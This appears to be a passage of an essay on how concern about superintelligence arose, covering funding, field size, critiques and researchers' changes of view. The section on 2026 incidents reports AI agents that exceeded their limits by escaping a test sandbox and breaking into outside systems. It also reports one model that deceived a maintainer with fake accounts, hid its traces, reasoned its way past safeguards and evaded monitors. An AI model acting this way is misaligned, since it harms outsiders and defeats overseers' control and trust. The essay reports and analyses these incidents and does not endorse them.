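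Some researchers also raised concerns before the large grants were made. In April 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever". In June Stanford University accepted Horvitz's proposal for a hundred-year study of AI. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as one of 18 topics and asked what research would help people understand and address a dangerous superintelligence.

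Horvitz expected delays in adopting useful AI to remain a bigger problem than the harms people feared, and another of his topics was whether anxiety about control might slow valuable research. But while his panel had wanted to reassure the public about loss of control, five years later he wanted somebody to study whether it could happen.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, and in October Elon Musk said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded in May 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people from the institutes that studied the risk. That month the institute published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Pueyo mentions a less generous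 interpretation of the gift, that Musk wanted to head off public hostility to AI before it hurt the industry.

Musk's $10 million cannot explain why Russell spoke out or why Horvitz wanted a study, because both acted before he gave it. Smaller, earlier donations may have had an indirect effect. The Singularity Institute had been running for 14 years by then and Bostrom's institute for nine, and their staff had produced many of the arguments that AI researchers were now discussing. Donors had helped to sustain work on the question outside the field, and they gave far more once some leading researchers had taken it up.

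### Grants and headcounts since 2015

The best-known later funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has strong ties to the effective altruism movement. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

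*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by one of the funder's own staff, reports that the funder's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 alone, about 15 times Musk's donation. The team has 11 staff and is one of the funder's three main teams working on AI risk. Transformer's total probably leaves some grants out, because otherwise only about $55 million would remain for everything the other two teams gave in 2025 and for all the grants of 2024.

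Some of the money came from outside effective altruism, including a grant of about €2 million that the European Research Council gave Bostrom in 2015. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community through his FTX Future Fund, but the fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Grba notes that a court sentenced him in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud and related crimes.

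*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the field's size. Stephen McAleese found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each employed on AI safety. He estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Government bodies were among the largest employers he listed, with 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 policy staff at the European AI Office. He put technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

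Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. McAleese had listed 10 posts at Russell's centre in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. He added that the method misses academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed posts dealt with the relevant risks.

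Estimates of growth vary even more. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers organisation within effective altruism, counts a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, which is growth of more than 50% a year. McAleese's fitted curves give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others, so the two sources must be counting different people in the early years.

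80,000 Hours attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training. Most people in the field therefore joined after donors had begun paying for jobs in it, but the pay was not necessarily why they became concerned about the risk. The number of people who wanted to do this work also grew far beyond the number of places donors funded. MATS, a donor-funded programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and Transformer reports that it had become almost as selective as Harvard.

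### How the community sustains itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined this recruitment in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They looked at four sites, which CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, lists in an announcement of the work:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how members of the community behave and talk to one another. They concluded that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, which fuses members' moral convictions with their factual claims.

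One account of this community begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. The student finds forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future, decides to work on reducing the risk, and takes a job at a company building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums.

The community can reinforce its own belief in the risk. People who care a great deal about the far future have a reason to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive. A forecast that it will arrive soon makes a career in safety seem urgent, and the people who choose that career go on to write the papers, make the next forecasts and judge the prizes. Someone who enters the field this way may never meet an informed person who thinks the danger is small.

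Other evidence supports part of this account. 80,000 Hours tells people considering field-building that "dedication to the cause is critical" because it helps them inspire others. Transformer reports that even researchers who work on alignment for a living must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, a related forum.

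But most sciences have shared values, specialist vocabulary and members who judge one another's work. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. They also describe its practitioners as people interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites this as one of many examples of a tendency to define the whole field by catastrophe. Such a definition guarantees the finding that members of the field worry about catastrophe.

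### The gap between safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how separate these researchers are from AI safety researchers, using joint authorship rather than citations. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one safety or ethics keyword and that a language model classified as relevant. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

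They report that 83% of collaborations in the network were between authors on the same side. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and, separately, rewired the links at random. The real network was more divided than either random version. For example, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

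Some of the results are weaker than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides, and Roytburg and Miller infer from this that communication depends on a small elite. But the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled, so it mostly reflects a few people having very many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also classify 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, because their papers contain keywords from both sides. The 83% presumably leaves out collaborations with these people, though the paper does not explain this.

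The two sides also have more in common intellectually than socially. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,550 titles and abstracts and found that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. They warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, the view that the best choices are those with the best effects on the distant future.

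Neither study isolates the people who fear superintelligence, since safety papers also cover topics such as making models robust. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, too late to show how the concern arose, but the data make it plausible that safety and ethics researchers keep passing on different ideas of what the problem is. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

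### The charge that a funded ideology set the agenda

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace AI safety to ideologies with roots in eugenics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *Whose Safety?*, they argue that prominent people and organisations in AI safety have ties to these movements.

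Bostrom's career fits the claim that the movements overlap, since he went from the Extropians list to founding an institute that effective altruists admired. Grba adds that Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks discussed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent ones. This is good evidence about Bostrom but much weaker evidence about the hundreds of people who joined the field after 2015, many of whom work on technical questions with no obvious connection to eugenics.

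Grba criticises what he calls the "AI regime", a mixture of philosophy, techno-utopian fantasy, corporate interests and libertarian politics. He starts with how existential risk scholars compare causes. Many multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, and count possible future people as equal to living ones. Suppose one grant will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a future for a trillion people. By this method, the second grant is worth a million lives, but only 100 if its chance of success is really one in ten billion. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the choice between the grants depends on the donor's guess.

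Grba then argues that this way of thinking appeals to technology entrepreneurs, who pay for the research and give its leading figures influence as advisers to companies and governments. In return, talk of extinction makes the companies look responsible. It also supports their case that only a few large developers should be licensed to build the most advanced AI, and it distracts from the harm their products already do.

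This account explains why a company might welcome warnings about AI, but it doesn't show that donors told researchers what to conclude. Many people also worry about AI because they think the danger is likely and near, and they don't need tiny probabilities or trillions of future people to justify their concern. Grba is less convincing on the arguments themselves. He objects that a program has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, which doesn't address Bostrom's argument that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal.

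Pueyo accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous but criticises the agenda. He complains that researchers have treated the danger as a technical problem of giving the machine the goals its programmer wants, without questioning the economy in which companies build it. In his thought experiment, engineers solve the technical problem, but competition still favours firms whose machines maximise growth, and people may disappear or be exploited for no purpose. He also objects to experts keeping the subject to themselves. The AAAI study had urged AI researchers to take the lead on its moral and legal questions "and not leave it to others!" The complaint about a purely technical agenda has less force now that nearly half of the people McAleese counted work on policy, advocacy and similar matters.

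### What a belief's origin can settle

Defenders of the funders can reply that universities had neglected the question. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Government agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so donors who wanted it done had to pay for much of it themselves. This explains why the field relies so much on private money, but it does not show that the question deserved the money, since universities neglect plenty of bad questions too.

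Working outside universities also made it easier for mistakes to go uncorrected. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, may repeat the errors of ape-language research fifty years ago. Scientists who hoped that apes could use language read too much into what the apes did, and people who expect AI to go rogue might do the same with AI.

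The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Whether a machine would disable its off switch depends on how the machine works, not on who paid for the research. Similar fears also long predate effective altruism. Norbert Wiener published his warning in 1960, and *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the culture of AI safety to cybernetics as well as transhumanism.

The community's origins do matter to anyone who treats the number of worried experts as evidence. If donors mostly hire people who already believe in the danger, a thousand such people add little evidence beyond the arguments and observations that convinced them. A change of mind among researchers who did not depend on those donors is stronger evidence, so Selman's account of the years after the AAAI panel matters even though it gives no numbers.

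A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the community brought the danger of superintelligence into the mainstream. The contributor argues that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already done so, and that recent progress in AI might have prompted the same public warnings anyway. But the newest of these films was nearly ten years old when the AAAI panel met, and the panel's members thought such stories were one reason for the public's mistaken fears. The films therefore do not explain why some researchers changed their minds over the next five years.

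## Rising capability and misbehaviour in AI systems

AI has improved enormously since the AAAI panel met in 2009, whereas the films that supposedly taught people to fear it were already old by then. If that progress changed researchers' minds, we would expect them to have started talking differently about superintelligence soon after each visible jump in ability. They did after the jump in image recognition and after ChatGPT's release, but hardly at all after two other famous advances.

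### From image recognition to GPT-4

In 2012 neural networks, a decades-old invention, suddenly became much better at recognising objects in pictures. Burden and colleagues credit faster hardware, which let engineers train far larger networks. From about 1960 to 2010, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years. For the next five years it doubled about every six months.

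The way AI researchers talked about superintelligence changed within about two years. By mid-2014, before Bostrom's book came out, Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz had both raised concerns. Bart Selman attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception.

In March 2016 a program from Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The match mostly gave an example to people who were already worried about AI, such as MIRI's staff. It is hard to find a similarly large change in researchers' views of the risk after the match. The Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's $10 million donation had come more than a year earlier. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, which produced principles that mention superintelligence by name, but the institute had been working towards such agreements since before the match.

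OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could do sums, summarise articles, write essays and hold conversations if a user described the task or gave a few examples. In 1973, James Lighthill had seen no progress towards a general-purpose program. Burden and colleagues, specialists in existential risk, thought models of this kind were the first to come close to one, but in a chapter published in 2023 they still called them "stochastic parrots" and thought them of little practical use.

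The reaction to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much faster. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both later said that their concern had grown partly because of what language models could do.

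The main arguments about superintelligence were at least nine years old by 2023, so they cannot explain why so many researchers spoke up that year. Rising capability is a better explanation, but GPT-3 had already shown much of the same generality and drawn little response. One difference is that anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Researchers who had ignored GPT-3 could now test a model in an afternoon, and journalists were asking them about it. There were also organisations ready to write statements and collect signatures, which had not been true in 2012.

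### Agents and the Riemann hypothesis

Since 2023 much of the progress has been in agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, helped develop a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete some versions of this task that would take people weeks.

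That month METR (2026) also published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some software problems that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR did not have enough hard problems to find the model's limits, but still thought it was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

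On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computers to solve the same problem. Nothing like that happened, but this is only weak evidence against his warning, which concerned a machine with no other goal and the power to rearrange planets. The proof also came too late to explain any of the warnings up to September 2026.

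### The OpenAI agents that reached the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model could exploit software flaws. It had isolated the test from the internet and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents reached the internet, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from the September paper on the intelligence explosion.

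*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Its discussion of lessons covered reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its designers did not want. In 1972, John McCarthy had described an extreme form of this, in which a machine controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. The episode also fits Norbert Wiener's warning that people may not know they should switch a machine off until it is too late. The agents had been exchanging messages through an internal tool since May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage,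 but OpenAI did not stop them before they attacked another company.

OpenAI added that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. It promised stronger barriers around its research systems and closer monitoring of what models write while they reason. Stan reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September.

### The attack on a software project

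The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in its own testing the same month. In a cybersecurity exercise, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and did not tell them to avoid deceiving outsiders.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

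In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI wrote that deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". The test was partly at fault, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

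### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They let the model continue from there in a simulation without internet access, and ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of added information.

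Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, by carrying it out, attempting it or preparing for it. When the researchers asked the model directly about the situation after about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it did not act on that conclusion during the trials. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

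Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards a simulation, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favours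 conclusions that allow a model to finish its task, but they had little information about how developers had trained the models.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July attack was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
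|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
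| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have overcome the obstacles. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, but GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

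Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5's reasoning did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

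### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's first response, in August, was that the incident showed a need for broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. In October it criticised its own model more harshly, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

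Anthropic had found four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

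In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the configuration error for incidents of this kind and said they were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The letter's defence is poor in any case, because a system with harmless goals can still do damage by the means it uses, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory and Steve Omohundro's of the chess robot.

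### METR's review

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

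Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

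This kind of reassurance holds only while the models' abilities remain limited, and in June METR had already failed to find the limits of Mythos 5. In November, after a separate study with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

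### Progress as a reason to build

The same progress also made superintelligence more attractive. The September paper that cites the OpenAI incident as a warning also predicts that automated research will bring medical cures and other benefits years sooner, Stan reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a critic that the company's efforts to raise safety standards work much better "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Among other things, the critic objected to $500 billion in deals for computing power, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business, according to Mowshowitz.

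Rising capability therefore explains why fewer researchers could treat superintelligence as remote, but not why some came to see it mainly as a risk while others, who saw the same systems, became keener to build it. Seeing it as a risk also required a view about what a more capable machine would do. In April 2026 Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* linked the behaviour of an earlier Mythos model to researchers' decades-old worries. It suggested that a stronger model with similar tendencies, if told to solve the climate crisis, might consider eliminating the people who cause it. Nobody has observed such behaviour, and the prediction rests on the older arguments about goals and means.

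### From tests to superintelligence

The 2026 incidents are poor evidence that people could never control a superintelligence. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. Ordinary precautions also worked, as a maintainer refused the code and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. No agent in AISI's runs tried to escape its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI also did not report that any agent resisted being switched off, which is the best-known prediction of Omohundro's argument.

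But some of these precautions may work less well against better models. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Monitoring is also vulnerable to a model's motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in one of its incidents, an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

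The incidents weaken an older reason for reassurance. McCarthy thought that robots would be unlikely to want power unless somebody programmed them to, and Arthur Samuel thought that a machine's apparent intentions could come only from its programmer. Mythos 5 invented people and deceived a stranger to finish a difficult exercise, which nobody had programmed it to do and which did not require a desire for power.

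## Researchers' own accounts of changing or keeping their views

The same AI systems alarmed some researchers and made others more eager to build, so the systems alone cannot explain why a particular researcher changed their mind. Several researchers have tried to explain their own change of view. Their accounts are easiest to compare by what each person believed before, what changed their mind and when, and what they did next.

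### How the Singularity Institute changed its aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky was once among the most impatient advocates of superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set 2010 as the target date for a machine that would redesign itself until it was more intelligent than people, and said 2005 would be better. He feared that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms, would wipe out humanity unless AI came first. I. J. Good had made much the same argument for haste during the nuclear arms race. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to fight AI regulation, or evade it if it passed, and noted that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

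He saw little danger in the machine itself. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. His first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. He thought this flaw in his theory was small and could have ignored it, but he was a perfectionist. He also felt he owed honesty to Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and probably wouldn't want an AI to kill him. So he tried, for the first time, to work out in technical detail how to give a machine a morality.

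That work led to *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but the institute still meant to build a superintelligent machine. In an undated early notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky gave the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". At that stage he regarded Friendly AI as a precaution to take "just to be sure".

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky dates his real change of mind to late 2002. He describes the cause in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also from 2008. He had been writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind it. He realised that this effect, human intelligence and natural selection were all examples of one general process that pushes the future towards a narrow range of outcomes, which he called optimisation. Such a process could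 steer the world anywhere, depending on which outcomes it favoured. He looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity by turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone whom reasoning alone persuaded, because no new AI system played any part in his change of mind. Afterwards he stopped trying to build the machine and began telling people that he was not ready to write code. He says this lowered his status among people who hoped to build general AI, because they respected only those who had a program or were about to start one.

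Yudkowsky's dates are uncertain. He admits in the 2008 posts that he remembers the important events but not their order, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he was writing, thought most of it had happened about a year earlier than he said, and remembered being relieved when a text, apparently *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in "late 2000 or early 2001". Yudkowsky announced the first draft in April 2001, so the commenter's date for it was a little early.

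Burden and colleagues could not date the change, and MIRI gives only the range 2000 to 2003. The documents suggest the institute's aim changed twice. By 2001 it wanted to build a superintelligence that was also friendly, and after late 2002 its founder, Yudkowsky, no longer thought anyone was ready to build one. The commenter may have been remembering the first change and Yudkowsky the second.

### Stuart Russell in Paris

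In Tech Europe's *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, Stuart Russell recalls that he had not worried about AI because he thought it was a very long way from posing any risk, and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became apparent. A sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014 gave him time to think about where the field was going. He saw no roadmap to AI that equalled people in every respect, but he realised that one could emerge, and he began to work on how people would stay in control if it did.

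Russell had asked the question in print about twenty years before he made it his own research problem. He told Quanta Magazine (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015) that the 1994 edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which he included because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about it. In Paris he came to think the question was urgent, partly because AI was progressing rapidly. In the same interview he marvelled at a program that had learned to play Atari games better than people within hours, starting with only the picture on the screen and the goal of a higher score.

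Russell was already worried about AI when he had the idea that journalists prefer to present as his turning point. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal on a winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that AI ought to improve the quality of human experience, and that a machine does not know what that is. The idea led to his proposed solution, machines that are unsure what people want. In *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville suggests that people may one day celebrate this as the moment when humanity began to defend itself. Russell told de Quetteville that finding his own field to be a possible threat to his species was no great shock, since he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

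Russell drafted an open letter in January 2015 and later set up a research centre at Berkeley. Yudkowsky concluded that building should wait, but Russell wanted more AI research, with a different objective for the machines.

### A student among the deep learning researchers

David Krueger, now an AI professor, became worried before he joined the field. In 2012 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Late that year he watched Geoffrey Hinton's free online course on neural networks, which covered a recent leap in image recognition and included a demonstration of a network that wrote text one letter at a time. The text was mostly nonsense but contained plausible new words. Krueger cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided to study deep learning, largely because he feared human extinction. He believes he was the second person to enter AI mainly for that reason.

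Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. Most had not thought about it, though he has since met a few who look forward to humanity being replaced. Over drinks, a colleague asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said it would eat the Earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were mad.

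Krueger recalls that after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, almost all the AI researchers he knew were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the press. He thinks they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. This explanation of the book's influence is less flattering than the usual one, that its arguments won people over. It also seems to conflict with Bart Selman's recollection that sentiment had changed by then among a good fraction of AI researchers. Both may be right, because Selman and Russell belonged to an older tradition of work on planning and reasoning, while Krueger was surrounded by people who built neural networks. If so, the neural network researchers began to worry later than the colleagues who had been alarmed by their success.

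Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, at the time blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction. Krueger remembers him arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. When Bengio emailed the research group about a radio interview in which he had played down the danger, Krueger disagreed. The discussion drew 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

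### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. While looking for ways to run neural networks on low-power hardware that worked more like the brain, he came to think that digital networks had an advantage brains could not match.

Engineers can run thousands of exact copies of one network on different computers and give each copy different data. As a copy learns, it adjusts the strengths of its connections. The computers then average these adjustments, so every copy ends up with what all of them have learned. People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, which is far slower.

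Hinton was also struck that a language model with perhaps a trillion connections knew much more than any one person, whose brain has around 100 trillion. He took this as a sign that the networks might have a better way of learning than the brain. The comparison overstates the networks' advantage, since they were trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

Neither point shows that such machines would be hard to control, but Hinton had believed that for years. At an event in 2015, Raffi Khatchadourian asked him about it for the *New Yorker* article *The Doomsday Invention*, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He told Nick Bostrom at the same event that he did not expect such AI before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". So in 2023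 he changed his mind about when such AI would arrive much more than about its danger. He said he left Google so that he could speak about the risks without considering the effect on the company.

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After ChatGPT appeared, he decided it might take only a few years or a couple of decades, and he told the US Senate so in July 2023. In an essay that August, he wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and he suspected this difficulty had kept him from facing the question earlier. He later chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that has no goals of its own.

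Bengio had known the main arguments for at least eight years, because one of his students had pressed him on them. They persuaded him only when ChatGPT made them seem urgent. But knowing them probably affected how he understood ChatGPT, since other people who tried it that winter saw only a useful chatbot.

### LeCun, Ng and Sutton

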